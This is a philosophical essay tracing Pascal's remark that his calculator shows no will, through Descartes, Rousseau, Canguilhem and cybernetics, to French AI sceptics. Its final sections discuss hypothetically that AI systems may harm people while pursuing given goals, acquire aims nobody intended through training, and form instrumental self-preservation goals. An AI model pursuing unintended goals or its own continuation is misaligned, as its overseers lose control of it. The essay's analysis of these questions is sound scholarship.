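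Some of Pascal's remarks suggest that animals have no will. "One is not miserable without feeling", he writes, adding that a ruined house is not miserable and only man is. This seems to imply that a beaten dog feels nothing, since otherwise it would be miserable too. Pascal could answer that misery also takes knowledge, since he says in fragment 114 that a tree does not know itself to be miserable, but his remark about the house mentions only feeling. The passage about bodies that fear the void is stronger evidence against animals having a will. If inclinations belong only to minds, and animals have no mind, then strictly speaking they have no inclinations. Pascal's examples there are falling bodies and the vacuum, and he may not have been thinking of animals, but he stated the rule without exceptions.

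### The dogs at Port-Royal

Pascal heard people argue about these things at Port-Royal, an abbey near Paris and the centre of the Jansenist movement. In January 1655 he spent three weeks there with the solitaries, laymen and priests who had retired to the abbey to pray and study. Nicolas Fontaine, who knew the place well, recalled in his memoirs that almost all the solitaries talked about automata. He wrote that they beat dogs with complete indifference and laughed at anyone who pitied the animals. They said the dogs were clocks, and their cries only the noise of a little spring being disturbed. They also nailed animals to boards by their four paws and cut them open alive to watch the blood circulate.

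Yamajo says the doctrine appealed to them because it seemed to support the immortality of the soul, made eating meat easier on the conscience, and permitted experiments like these. But not everyone at Port-Royal agreed. According to *Le corps-machine et le vrai homme*, Louis-Isaac Lemaistre de Saci, the priest who was Pascal's spiritual guide, did not much favour Cartesianism. The duke of Liancourt, who loved hunting, thought that animals could feel. Some of the children in the Port-Royal schools did not believe their teachers, who told them that a dog groaning as it was beaten to death was only a machine.

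Pascal's calculator also makes a noise, because a lever drops at every carry, but nobody took the clicking as a sign of pain. The strictest solitaries had to say that the difference between this sound and a dog's cry did not matter. Pascal evidently thought there was a difference worth writing down. This does not prove that he disagreed with them, because they knew that the cries made people talk of pain and thought those people were wrong. A solitary could have accepted Pascal's sentence if it meant only that animals do things that make people say they have will.

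Liancourt's two dogs, which took turns at the roasting spit until one of them hid in the attic, are an awkward case for the solitaries' view that animals are machines. The story is better evidence of will than of reason. The cook wanted the dog to turn the spit, but it hid for reasons of its own, and its companion wanted the turns kept. No arithmetic machine has ever avoided its work in this way. One can imagine a spring that makes one dog hide and another that makes its companion fetch it, but a mechanical explanation of this kind would need many springs. This story also comes from Fontaine's memoirs, which were not printed until 1736, so the details may have been embellished.

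Pascal replied to a different story of Liancourt's, about a pike and a frog. He denied that they did anything else "d'esprit", meaning anything else that would show a mind, but he did not mention will. He and the duke could both have been right, if animals want things but cannot reason about them. The company at Port-Royal argued over whether a dog is a clock as if that were a single question, but Pascal treats thought and will as separate things in his note on the machine.

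Descartes had been more careful than his admirers. In his letter to the Marquess of Newcastle in 1646, he allowed that since animals have organs not very different from ours, one might conjecture that some thought goes with those organs, though a much less perfect kind. Writing to Henry More in February 1649, he was warier. He granted that animals have eyes, ears and tongues like ours, so that they probably have feeling like ours, and that if our feeling includes thought, theirs should include something similar. But he added that everyone has found this argument persuasive since childhood, which was his way of calling it a prejudice. Later in the same letter he explained what he was denying them:

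- He denied them thought.
- He did not deny them life, which he took to consist only in the heat of the heart.
- He did not even deny them feeling, so far as it depends on the organs of the body.

He also wrote that animals clearly show us their natural movements of anger, hunger and fear through their voices or other bodily movements. He thought his opinion was more kind to people than cruel to animals, because it clears people of any suspicion of crime when they kill and eat animals.

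Ferdinand Alquié, who edited Descartes's works, could not understand how Descartes could concede feeling to animals, since Descartes held that feeling is a mode of thought and that animals do not think. A character in Vax's dialogue answers that people never stop thinking and so cannot feel without thinking, whereas animals feel without being conscious that they do. This makes sense of the words "so far as it depends on the organs of the body", but it leaves open whether a feeling of which a dog is not conscious can hurt it, and so whether the solitaries hurt the dogs they beat with sticks.

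Descartes conceded nearly everything that might lead someone to say a dog has will. He agreed that hunger draws a dog towards meat and fear holds it back, but he refused to call the result will because he kept that word for thinking beings. If Pascal used the word for the pull of hunger and fear, he and Descartes might have disagreed only about terminology. But Yamajo suspects that Pascal knew only the simpler doctrine of the *Discourse*, which Descartes wrote before he made these concessions.

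The argument continued for about fifteen years after Pascal's death, mostly over whether the doctrine agreed with Augustine. Jean-Baptiste Duhamel wrote in 1672 that since animals see and hear, they must also feel pain and pleasure, and therefore cannot be mere machines. He assumed that a machine cannot feel, which would mean that nobody could believe both that animals are automata and that they have a will. Descartes's letter to More and Pascal's note on pleasure both cast doubt on that assumption.

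Pascal also had less reason than most Cartesians to deny animals a will. Descartes says in the *Discourse* that few errors lead weak minds further from virtue than the belief that animals have souls like ours, because it makes people think they too have nothing to expect after death. Yamajo points out that Pascal never uses immortality to separate people from animals, and treats it as a question that each person must face and that science can't settle. Pascal did not follow Descartes out of loyalty either. Beyssade (2017), in *L'Image de Descartes et du cartésianisme dans le Port-Royal de Sainte-Beuve*, reports the nineteenth-century critic Sainte-Beuve's view that Pascal had seen by 1658 the danger to faith in Descartes's reliance on reason, while Arnauld never saw it or never wanted to.

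### How much to build on the note

Pascal may have had a simpler purpose, which was to defend the beast-machine doctrine. If a box of brass wheels can come closer to thought than anything animals do, then a mechanism could surely do what animals do, and none of it requires a mind. This is a respectable argument, and it would explain why he compared his calculator with animals. But it covers only thought. Pascal says the machine does nothing that suggests it has a will, so it can't serve as an example of how wheels might produce one. A Cartesian could answer that God builds better machines than Pascal did, but couldn't use Pascal's machine to prove it. If Pascal had been writing only to defend the doctrine, he would have done better to leave out the remark about will.

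If the sentence is a reading note, it may not be a considered opinion. Pascal might have been jotting down an objection to Descartes that he meant to answer, or repeating what people ordinarily say about animals. Yamajo similarly argues that animals in the *Pensées* serve an argument with the unbeliever, who already agrees that beasts are inferior, and that they need not refer to any real animals. This may be true of some fragments, but he does not quote the note on the machine, and his reading fits it poorly. The note refers to a real machine, of which examples survive, and its comparison with animals makes sense only if one thinks of what real animals do. Still, a few words that Pascal perhaps dictated and never developed are a weak basis for a theory of animal will.

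Pascal almost certainly thought that animals behave in ways that make people credit them with will, and that his machine does not behave this way. Both plausible ways of parsing *comme les animaux* imply at least this. He probably also thought people were right about animals, provided that will means appetite, a pull towards some things and away from others that needs no reasoning. The best evidence for this is the horse's oats and the dog's cord, and the best evidence against it is his rule that only minds have inclinations. On this interpretation, he could have believed that animals are automata, as Marguerite Périer and Baillet say he did, because he thought an automaton could have leanings. Nothing suggests that he thought animals had the will described in his religious writings, which can turn to God or away from him. His papers do not settle whether he thought a horse feels its hunger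 or only acts on it.

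## How will came to be reserved for humans and purpose for the makers of machines

Pascal distinguished animals from his machine by their will. Over the next three centuries, several writers in French grouped animals with machines and reserved will for human beings. To do so, they had to narrow the meaning of "will", because a hungry dog clearly wants food. Others argued that a machine gets its purpose from whoever builds or uses it. Pascal's note contains neither idea, though both are now so familiar that it is easy to read them into it.

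### Rousseau on the power to choose

The debate about animals had already begun to depend on the question of freedom. Followers of Descartes reasoned that animals feel nothing, because a just God would not let innocent creatures suffer. *Traces du mécanisme cartésien au XVIIIe siècle* (Charles, 2006) describes David-Renaud Boullier's reply of 1728. Boullier held that animals do feel, but that only people are free. He argued that only free beings can deserve anything, since only they can do good or evil, so an animal's pain is not a punishment and does not make God unjust.

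Rousseau went further in his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). He wanted to know what human beings were like before they had laws or property, so he had to say what distinguished them from other animals. His argument runs as follows:

1. Every animal is an ingenious machine. Nature has given it senses so that it can wind itself up and, to some extent, protect itself from damage.
2. The human body is a machine of the same kind. But nature does everything in an animal, whereas a human being contributes to his own actions as a free agent.
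3. Animals have ideas, because they have senses, and they even combine their ideas up to a point. In this, people differ from them only in degree.
4. Nature commands and the animal obeys. A human being feels the same pull but recognizes that he is free to give in or resist.
5. Physics can explain something of how the senses work and how ideas form. It explains nothing about the power to choose or the feeling of having that power, which are purely spiritual.

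Unlike Pascal, who ranked animals low in thought but gave them will, Rousseau gives them a share of thought but denies them will. He does this by replacing willing with choosing, when he writes of the power "de vouloir ou plutôt de choisir" (of willing, *or rather* of choosing). A horse that wants its oats has will in the sense Pascal probably had in mind, but it has the power of choice in Rousseau's sense only if it could also want the oats and turn them down.

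His examples are weaker than his argument. He says that a pigeon would starve beside a dish of the best meat, and a cat on a heap of fruit or grain, although either could live on the food it scorns if it thought of trying it. People, he says, instead indulge themselves into fevers, because "the will still speaks when nature is silent". But cats need meat, so a cat has good reason to refuse fruit, and pigeons readily learn new ways to get food when somebody rewards them. Even if both animals behaved as he says, that would show only that they refuse some foods, not that they never choose between two things they do eat.

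The argument therefore rests on the fourth step, the inner sense of being free. The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza had attacked this kind of evidence eighty years earlier. He wrote that a stone flying through the air, if it could think, would believe that it kept moving because it wanted to. On his view, people feel free because they know their desires but not what causes them. Rousseau does not answer this objection, but he concedes that the matter is open to dispute. He then offers a difference between humans and animals that he thinks is beyond dispute, the human capacity for self-improvement. He writes that an animal becomes within a few months what it will be all its life, and that its species is the same after a thousand years as it was in the first.

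Rousseau's claim here closely resembles Pascal's remark that bees made their hexagons as exactly a thousand years ago as they do today. Rousseau may not have borrowed it, since the preface in which Pascal discusses the bees seems not to have been printed before 1779, and Rousseau doesn't mention Pascal here. Two people who believed that animals make no progress could easily have chosen the same round number independently.

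### Maine de Biran on effort

Pierre Maine de Biran (1766–1824), a French official who wrote philosophy but published little of it, looked for the will in ordinary acts such as raising an arm. A person who raises his arm feels himself exerting a force and the arm resisting. If a doctor raises it for him, he feels it move but makes no effort. Biran held that a person first knows himself as a self in willed effort, rather than in thinking as Descartes had held, because in effort he experiences himself as the cause of something. He feels the effort and the resistance together, so there is no prior self that later discovers it has a body.

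Biran also separated will from desire. One can desire good weather, but one can will only what seems to lie in one's power, such as moving an arm. He held that animals have pleasures, pains and appetites and move in response to them, but lack a self that knows itself as the cause. On his account, a dog straining at its lead has no will, even though it shows every outward sign of effort.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume had already raised a difficulty for this view in 1748. Someone whose arm has just become paralysed may try to move it and feel the same exertion as before, although the arm stays still. Hume argued that we learn from experience which parts of the body we can move, and do not perceive any power passing from the will to the limb. Biran replied that people need not understand their nerves and muscles to feel that they are acting. That is true, but it does not answer the case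 of the paralysed man. The feeling of effort may be how people come to think of themselves as causes, but it cannot prove that they are.

Biran read Rousseau closely, so Rousseau probably had some influence on him. Biran's view also resembles Pascal's note, but this does not show that Pascal influenced him, and their methods differ in an important way. Pascal asked what the machine does that could make an observer say it has will, whereas Rousseau and Biran relied on what a person finds in himself, which no observer can see.

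### An engine that takes one of two courses

Pascal's machine never had to choose between options. The first machine designed to do so in a general way was the Analytical Engine, which the English mathematician Charles Babbage planned in the 1830s and never finished building. In 1840 he lectured on it in Turin, and Luigi Menabrea, a young military engineer from Chambéry, wrote up the lectures in a memoir published in French in 1842. Ada Lovelace then translated the memoir. According to the recollection quoted in *Les regrets de Babbage*, Babbage asked her why she had not written a paper of her own on a subject she knew so well. She added long notes to the translation, and the two texts appeared together in 1843 as *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq.*

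Menabrea mentions Pascal's calculator but not the note about will. He calls the machine a curiosity that shows its inventor's powerful intellect but is of little use. He says it really performs only addition and subtraction and, like most such machines, needs somebody to direct it continually, which allows errors.

Menabrea was also less impressed by calculation itself than Pascal, who had found it remarkable that wheels could come close to thought. Menabrea argued that mathematical work has a mechanical part, which follows fixed laws, and a part that requires reasoning. In his view, the mechanical part had never needed much thought. His example was the enormous set of tables that the French government ordered from the engineer Gaspard de Prony. Mathematicians prepared the formulas, and about eighty people, most of whom knew only how to add and subtract, filled in the intermediate values.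 Babbage realized that a machine could do the work of those eighty.

In the Analytical Engine, punched cards like those that control a patterned loom determine which operations to perform, and on which numbers. A "store" holds the numbers and a "mill" does the arithmetic. The cards can also make the next step depend on a result. Suppose the engine multiplies (2x + 3x²) by (4x + 5x²). This gives four terms:

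8x² + 12x³ + 10x³ + 15x⁴

The middle terms can be combined only if their exponents are equal, so the cards make the mill subtract one exponent from the other. Here 3 − 3 = 0, which brings other cards into operation, and the mill adds 12 and 10 to get 22x³. If the second bracket had been (4x + 5x⁵), the exponents would have been 3 and 6, and the terms would have stayed separate because the difference was not zero. Nobody intervenes to decide, as Lovelace stresses in a footnote, where she writes that the engine can discover which of several contingencies has occurred and shape its future course accordingly.

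Rousseau would surely not have called this choosing. The cards control the engine just as nature controls the pigeon. Having two courses available makes no difference if the exponents determine which one the engine takes. Adding a wheel that spins at random and sometimes sends the engine the wrong way would not help either, because Rousseau requires a being that recognizes its freedom, and a random wheel does not recognize anything.

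Biran would have looked for effort as the sign of a will. The engine's gears resist whatever drives them, but no part of the engine feels that resistance as a response to its own effort. When an operator works out 1648 − 725 on Pascal's calculator, he feels the weight of the levers as he dials, so any will involved would be his.

Neither philosopher could have named anything a machine might do to change his mind, so no future invention could refute their position. But the position creates a difficulty, because nobody feels another person's effort or freedom either. People attribute a will to others because their bodies and behaviour are similar to their own, and the same reasoning strongly supports attributing one to dogs.

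### Whose purpose the engine serves

Rousseau writes that people seek knowledge only because they want to enjoy things, and that it is inconceivable that someone without desires or fears would take the trouble to reason. Pascal's machine has neither, but it does sums only because a clerk wants the total, so one may still ask whose desire is behind the calculation.

Menabrea writes that the engine does not think and is "simply an automaton which acts according to the laws imposed upon it". It runs by itself, like a watch, but he insists that its laws come from outside. He gives the example of a formula whose value becomes π when one of its terms is infinite. The engine could never detect this, because it cannot interpret results. But a mathematician who has foreseen the case can include a card that supplies π at the right moment. The engine would then appear to have understood something that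 only the mathematician understood.

Menabrea concludes that the engine does not reflect, but may be considered the being that carries out the conceptions of intelligence. Lovelace attached her Note G to this sentence, and wrote there that the engine has no pretensions to originate anything and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. She was warning readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers and was thinking of mathematical truths. The claim that a machine cannot originate an aim goes further than hers.

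The English mathematician Alan Turing replied in 1950 that machines often took him by surprise. This is a fair answer to the claim that programmers foresee everything their instructions lead to. It does not address whether machines have aims of their own, because a machine can surprise its programmer by how it reaches a goal the programmer gave it.

### Canguilhem on machines and organisms

Georges Canguilhem (1904–1995), a French philosopher who also trained as a doctor, turned this into an argument about life. *Canguilhem : « Machine et organisme »*, a set of French class notes, collects the main passages of his essay of that name, which began as a lecture in 1946–47. He argued that an organism builds, maintains, regulates and repairs itself, whereas a machine needs someone else to build it and usually to repair it.

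Canguilhem says that a machine has more purpose than an organism, because its purpose is rigid and single. An organism has less purpose but more potential, since its organs can take on new work. A small child with brain damage that paralyses the right side of the body may still learn to speak, because other parts of the brain take over language. No part of Pascal's calculator can take over another part's work. If one of the levers breaks, the next wheel gets no carry until a craftsman repairs the lever.

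Canguilhem adds that life tolerates monstrosities, but there are no monster machines. A two-headed calf may live for a while in its own way. A calculator that adds seven and five and gets thirteen is broken by its maker's standard, since its wheels turn as smoothly as before. In his medical thesis of 1943, Canguilhem had argued that living things set their own norms. Too much cold is bad *for the dog*, whatever its owner thinks, and a healthy dog can adjust to a colder house.

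"Setting its own norms" can't mean choosing them from nothing, because animals would fail that test, and so would most people. A dog inherits its need for warmth, much as a machine receives its function from a builder. Canguilhem's argument is better read as a claim about whom things go well or badly for. Freezing is bad for the dog itself, whereas a calculator's breakdown is a loss only to its owner. This reading would put animals back where Pascal left them, apart from machines. But self-repair is a poor sign of the difference, because an engineer can build a machine that switches to a spare part when one fails, and the owner would still be the one who cared whether it worked.

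### A purpose in the behaviour itself

In the same year as Canguilhem's thesis, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which defined purpose without mentioning builders or inner experience. They called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a goal, a final state in which the thing reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. They were especially interested in behaviour guided by feedback, where signals from the goal correct the movement during its course.

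Their example was a torpedo that seeks its target. If the sound of the ship is louder on the left, the rudder turns the torpedo left until the difference disappears, and if the ship changes course, so does the torpedo. A clock does not qualify because, although somebody made it for a purpose, its hands are not heading for any final state. Pascal's machine fails for the same reason. It stops wherever the operator stops dialling, and if a wheel slipped, it would carry on from the wrong digit without correcting the error.

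This definition was useful because it let engineers and physiologists study a torpedo and a reaching hand with the same mathematics. It also separated the maker's purpose from purposeful behaviour in the machine, which Menabrea had kept together. A machine made for a purpose, such as a clock, need not behave purposefully, and an observer can recognize purposeful behaviour without knowing who made the machine.

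The American philosopher Richard Taylor objected to this account of purpose in 1950, arguing that people can pursue things that do not exist. An alchemist looking for the philosopher's stone has a purpose, but there is no stone for him to reach and no signal from it to correct his course. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, argued in 1953 that serving a purpose is different from having one. An animal has to keep acting in order to go on existing, so its goals matter to it, while a torpedo is the same object whether it is running or in storage. A naval officer picks the torpedo's target, and if he picks a friendly ship by mistake, the torpedo will correct its course towards that ship just as accurately.

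Correcting towards a target is therefore not the same as choosing it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that feedback gives a machine aims of its own, but it does not show that the 1943 definition is wrong. A hungry dog did not choose to be hungry, and a conscript does not choose his enemy, yet both act with a purpose. The torpedo's behaviour is also directed at a goal, and the danger to a ship is the same whoever chose that goal.

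### How Canguilhem read Pascal's note

Rousseau, Biran and Menabrea developed ideas comparable to Pascal's note, but there is no good evidence that any of them had it in mind. Canguilhem certainly did. He quotes the note in full in *The brain and thought* (Canguilhem, 1980), a lecture given at the Sorbonne, and his comments on it show how far the meaning of "will" had shifted.

Canguilhem readily accepts the first half of Pascal's sentence. Computers come closer to thought than Pascal's machine did, if thinking means calculating and reasoning. He has more trouble with the second half, which attributes will to animals but not to the machine. He says one might think Pascal improperly stretched the word "will" to cover all sorts of behaviour guided by the needs of living things. But we must grant will to at least one animal, the human being who invents machines and wants effects that he has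 never experienced. His example is Pascal himself, who built fifty versions of his calculator before he was satisfied. Pascal's sentence doesn't mention the inventor, but Canguilhem makes him the best example of will and leaves the will of other animals in doubt.

Canguilhem then attributes to Pascal the view that no mechanical device could ever have such a motive, and later says that Pascal considers will a power no machine can simulate. But Pascal's note concerns only what people have reason to say about one machine. Canguilhem may well be right about machines in general, but he needs his own argument for that broader claim.

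He argues that it is impossible to conceive of a machine motivated by the project of building a machine, and that the computer did not ultimately originate with a computer. The second point is true, since people built the first computers and had reasons for doing so. But a thing's origin does not determine what it can later do. Living things descend from matter that had no wants, and some of them now want to build calculators. His argument therefore depends on the first claim, and it is hard to tell whether such a machine is impossible or merely beyond our imagination.

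Canguilhem supports the view that purpose belongs to the makers of machines with a claim about invention. He says a computer can calculate a rocket's path but could not have formulated the law of gravitation, and that one can imagine a machine crying "eureka" only over a problem whose data and constraints somebody had given it. He contrasts such a machine with the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who was stepping onto a bus when he saw the answer to a problem he had abandoned several times. In 1996, however, a program proved the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove for about sixty years, and programs have gone much further since. The proof counts against Canguilhem's view of invention, but it doesn't show that the program had a project of its own, because mathematicians had posed the conjecture and wanted it proved.

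Canguilhem also considers robots that might count against Pascal's claim, such as the electronic "tortoises" of the neurophysiologist Grey Walter, which people readily believed could adapt and learn. He notes that when the psychologist Henri Piéron needed a French word for "behaviour" in 1908, he took *comportement* from Pascal. Psychologists who studied behaviour then stopped referring to thought and consciousness, and defined intelligence as correcting one's course when an obstacle stands between a creature and what it needs. By that definition, the tortoises are fairly intelligent. Canguilhem objects that such accounts leave out meaning. He says intelligent machines produce relations between the data people give them, but have no relation to what the user intends to do with the result.

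His worry was partly political. He thought talk of conscious machines and artificial brains had turned from a scientific model into advertising, and that it helped to hide the people who make decisions behind the anonymity of the machine. Arguing with the calculator would not have helped a taxpayer in Rouen who objected to his bill, but it would have suited the tax office.

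## The French argument that AI cannot set its own ends

Since 2017, several French specialists in artificial intelligence have told the public not to fear a revolt of the machines, because machines want nothing. They disagree about what exactly a machine lacks, but most of what they say fits into one argument:

1. AI systems calculate.
2. Calculation does not produce a will.
3. Without a will, a system has no aims of its own.
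4. Without aims of its own, a machine cannot turn against people.
5. Fears of a machine revolt are therefore misplaced.

Pascal could have accepted the first two steps for his calculator, which did sums and gave no sign of wanting anything. But the argument has to cover every AI system, including ones nobody has built yet, so its second step is a much broader claim than the one in his note.

People also calculate, and they have wills, so the sceptic must mean that AI systems *only* calculate and that people do something else as well. But the philosopher Daniel Andler and the roboticist Mehdi Khamassi explain in *IA, quo vadis ?* (2026) that one version of the AI founders' original ambition treated human intelligence as itself the product of an information-processing system, the brain. Someone who extends this view to the whole mind will say that the right kind of calculation already produces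 a will in people.

The fourth step is true almost by definition if "turn against" means rebel, since rebelling requires wanting something that those in charge don't. But the step is false if the phrase means doing people serious harm in pursuit of a goal, as some of the sceptics' own examples show.

### Ganascia's two senses of autonomy

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, asked in the subtitle of *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017) whether we should fear artificial intelligence. The "singularity" is the supposed moment when machines outstrip people and escape their control. Ganascia (2018) drew a distinction that bears directly on this question in *La révolution de l'Intelligence artificielle (IA) en autonomie*, published in a defence journal.

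"Autonomy" comes from the Greek words for self and law. In the strict sense, an autonomous being makes its own laws. The word first applied to cities and states and then, from the Enlightenment on, to people who choose their own principles instead of taking them from religion or tradition. Engineers use it more loosely. They call a machine autonomous if a chain of physical causes leads from its sensors to its actions without a human in between. Ganascia thinks such machines should be called automata.

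His example is a car told to drive to the swimming pool. A car autonomous in the engineers' sense works out the route and goes there. A car autonomous in the strict sense might refuse because the parking is awkward or because it has better things to do. He argues that such a machine would be useless, because we could not make it serve our purposes. For the same reason, no responsible soldier would want a weapon that chose its targets by its own criteria.

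Ganascia makes the same distinction about "killer robots". In 2015 and 2017, AI researchers signed open letters warning that autonomous weapons would change war as much as gunpowder and the atomic bomb had. He replies that it depends on what it means for a weapon to "select" its target. If it means matching sensor data against a description that somebody supplied, such as the radar signature of a tank, there is nothing new in it, since a landmine already selects its target without AI. If it means that the weapon decides for itself whom to attack, he says, the state of the technology gives no idea how anyone would build one.

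He does not call strict autonomy impossible for machines. He wrote in 2018 that autonomous agents do not choose their own goals "today". He also argues that they are not really agents, because an agent is the origin of its actions and these machines only carry out instructions that people have written. He compares the "autonomous agent" to the German writer Georg Christoph Lichtenberg's joke about a knife that has no blade and is missing its handle.

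The distinction is clear and useful, but it sets a very high standard. Ganascia says that no human being is fully autonomous in the strict sense, since hunger, pain and anger interfere. A horse that wants its oats also falls short of this standard, although it probably has will in Pascal's sense, so what Ganascia finds missing from machines differs from what Pascal found missing from his. The article does not mention Pascal, and the two are alike only in how they argue.

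Something can also be dangerous without giving itself laws. A wolf acts on hunger, and it may still eat a traveller. A landmine is a stronger example, because it has neither autonomy nor appetite and still kills people. Ganascia rightly uses landmines to show that automatic weapons are nothing new, but they also show that step 4 fails if "turning against people" includes killing the wrong people.

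His remark that nobody would want an unpredictable machine is a good reason to expect that nobody will build a disobedient car on purpose, but not that nobody will build one by accident. He also begins the article by observing that engineers call machines "autonomous" when their behaviour is both effective and unpredictable, so some customers evidently accept unpredictability.

### Julia's toolbox

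Luc Julia makes a simpler case. The Sénat (2025), which called him to a hearing that June, introduced him as the designer of the voice assistant Siri and the scientific director of Renault. According to ActuIA's short profile, *Luc Julia*, he published *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial Intelligence Does Not Exist") in 2019 to answer falsehoods on the subject. In 2025 he published a book on generative AI, which produces text and images, and asserted in its subtitle that artificial intelligence *still* does not exist.

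In *Mythes et réalités des Intelligences Artificielles génératives*, a talk given that December, Julia (2025) called AI a toolbox. He said that tools are better than we are at what they are for, as a hammer is at driving nails, "mais c'est nous qui décidons" (but we are the ones who decide). He also said that generative AI generates without creating anything, and that the person who types the instruction does the creating.

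He also called Pascal's calculator of 1642 the first AI in history. He is the only one of these three sceptics to mention Pascal here, and he cites the machine rather than the note about will, which would have suited his argument well.

The calculator supports Julia's argument less well than it seems to. Its operator decides what the sum is for and chooses every step, so "we decide" is true of both. Julia's next example is the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. IBM's engineers decided that it should win at chess, but they did not decide its moves, and could not have done so, since Kasparov would have beaten them easily. Someone who gives a machine a goal and leaves the steps to it decides only the goal, which is little reassurance if one of the steps causes harm.

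The word "tool" describes how people use a thing, so calling something a tool does not settle whether it has a will. To a farmer, a sheepdog is a tool that works under his orders and does a job better than he could, but Pascal would probably have said that it has a will. To find out whether a thing wants anything, one has to examine the thing itself.

Julia's remarks on creativity don't address whether AI can set its own ends. A machine might produce original work without wanting anything, and dogs want things even though they don't make art. He also complains that general chatbots make many mistakes, which is a reason to check their answers but isn't evidence about their aims.

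Of the three sceptics, Julia leaves the least room for change. He expects new kinds of AI, more specialized or combining logic with statistics, but he presents human control as part of what AI is rather than a stage in its development. A machine that did set its own ends would fall outside his definition, which makes his position hard to refute but also less informative.

### Devillers and conatus

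Laurence Devillers, a professor of artificial intelligence at the Sorbonne, studies robots that detect and imitate emotions. She wrote in 2020 that machines have, for now, no body in the sense of viscera, hormones and skin. She argued that they have no intention, pleasure or desire of their own, and therefore no *conatus*. Spinoza used this Latin word for "striving" to mean the effort by which a thing tries to go on existing.

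She said so because people may take a robot's response for sympathy, as when it detects sadness in a voice and replies that it is sad too. She had tried such robots in care homes with about fifty residents, whose average age was 85. The residents were curious and amused, and did not think the robots understood them. But she worried that a frail person might risk her life to rescue a fallen robot, even though the robot feels nothing.

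Devillers comes closer to Pascal's note than Ganascia or Julia does, because she distinguishes animals from machines. She says that animals can feel emotions and suffer, while robots only simulate emotions. The solitaries of Port-Royal, who took a dog's cry for the noise of a spring, thought that people were fooled by animals, much as she thinks they are by robots, but her case is much better. However, she draws on Spinoza and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, not on Pascal.

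Spinoza's philosophy is an awkward source of support for Devillers, because the third part of his *Ethics* (1677) says that *every* thing strives, as far as it can, to persist in its being. This striving, or conatus, belongs to stones and would belong to robots too. Spinoza calls it "will" when he considers the mind alone, and "appetite" when he considers mind and body together. He defines desire as appetite together with consciousness of it. Devillers denies machines something closer to the felt desire of a living creature than to conatus. One can consistently hold that robots lack such desire, but Spinoza's general principle does not show that they do.

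A machine's efforts to preserve itself would not prove that it had a conatus in her sense either. Andler and Khamassi imagine a robot with the goal of becoming unbeatable at chess, which decides that it must first recharge its battery. The robot recharges only because it cannot play with a flat battery, whereas a hungry animal needs no further goal to make it eat. Recharging is therefore an instrumental goal, and it disappears if the robot can play just as well plugged into the wall.

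Devillers does not rule out that machines could one day have a will. She says that the autonomy of robots is "at present" always programmed by people, and that an artificial consciousness with feelings and free will has little chance of emerging by itself from current computer designs.

### From "shows no will" to "cannot have one"

Pascal wrote that his calculating machine did nothing that could make anyone say it had a will. Concluding from this that no machine can have a will requires assuming that all machines are like his in this respect, and that a machine that shows no sign of a will doesn't have one.

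Examining more machines helps with the first of these steps, but only up to a point. Descartes thought a machine that could converse was practically impossible, but chatbots now answer questions on almost any subject, whether or not they understand them. The lack of machines with a will is also weak evidence if hardly anyone has tried to build one. Andler and Khamassi recount how the first AI researchers, faced with the size of their task, provisionally set aside everything that seemed to involve an inner life, including consciousness, emotion and the sense of being the author of one's actions.

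A stronger argument would name something a will requires and a machine cannot have. The French sceptics suggest three candidates: ends that no programmer has fixed, a living body, and consciousness.

Ganascia says that AI systems only execute the instructions people have written for them. This describes an ordinary program, and it describes Pascal's calculator very well if one counts its gears as instructions, but it is a poor description of a trained system. Engineers write a procedure for adjusting the system's numbers, and running that procedure sets their values.

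In about the smallest possible case, a system multiplies its input by a number *w*, which starts at 1. The trainer shows it an example in which the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. The written instruction is to increase *w* by one tenth of the error times the input.

| Round | *w* | Output (2 × *w*) | Error | Added to *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 0.48 |
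| 3 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 1.44 | 0.288 |

The number gradually approaches 3, which gives the right answer, although no line of the program contains a 3. Anyone can predict this result, but a large language model has billions of such numbers, and its makers cannot tell from them what it will do in a new situation. The claim that a machine "only executes its instructions" is still true of the arithmetic, but we can no longer use it to work out what the system will pursue.

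The sceptic can reply, with good reason, that training still comes from outside. The trainer chose the example, and the example settled on 3, so a goal that a system acquires in training is still a given aim. This reply succeeds, but it widens the meaning of "given" from "written by a programmer" to include whatever training happens to produce. The sceptic can then no longer assume that a machine's aims can be looked up in its program, and a machine with only given aims may still pursue something that nobody wanted.

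The needs of Canguilhem's dog come from outside it and are still its own, and some people also take their goals from others. Andler and Khamassi mention students so obedient to their parents' and teachers' goals that they have little autonomy and become machines for solving problems. If an outside origin does not matter, the sceptic needs another reason to say that a trained goal is not the machine's own. Canguilhem's reason would be that going without food is bad for the dog itself.

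Anyone who claims that a will needs a living body has to explain what the body contributes. Hunger and hormones signal an animal's needs and push it to act. An engineer can imitate this with a battery gauge and a rule for responding to it, and Devillers herself describes robots with sensors for "pain" and "pleasure", which learn to rate a person well after being stroked on the head and badly after being slapped. If such signals were enough, a robot could have a will without hormones. If they are not enough, presumably the reason is that the robot feels nothing when slapped, and the argument has shifted from the body to consciousness.

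Nobody knows what produces feeling. A sceptic might answer that only living bodies can feel, and may be right, but nobody can say that feeling requires skin and viscera. Devillers lists both among the things machines lack, then allows that engineers might simulate them.

Consciousness is the most plausible of the three candidates, because a will that nobody feels seems strange. She distinguishes consciousness as a set of mental operations, which some prototype robots already imitate in rudimentary form, from consciousness as felt experience, such as being in pain or feeling cold. She denies that robots have the second kind. But she also says that felt experience cannot be reduced to observable behaviour or to the workings of the brain, which leaves an outsider with no way to test for it. Her denial may well be correct, but nobody could establish it by examining the robot. Her argument is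 therefore far removed from Pascal's note, which was about what the machine does.

Even a proof that no machine can be conscious would not weaken step 4, because a machine can act without feeling anything, as a chess program does when it takes a queen.

### Robots that choose their own sub-goals

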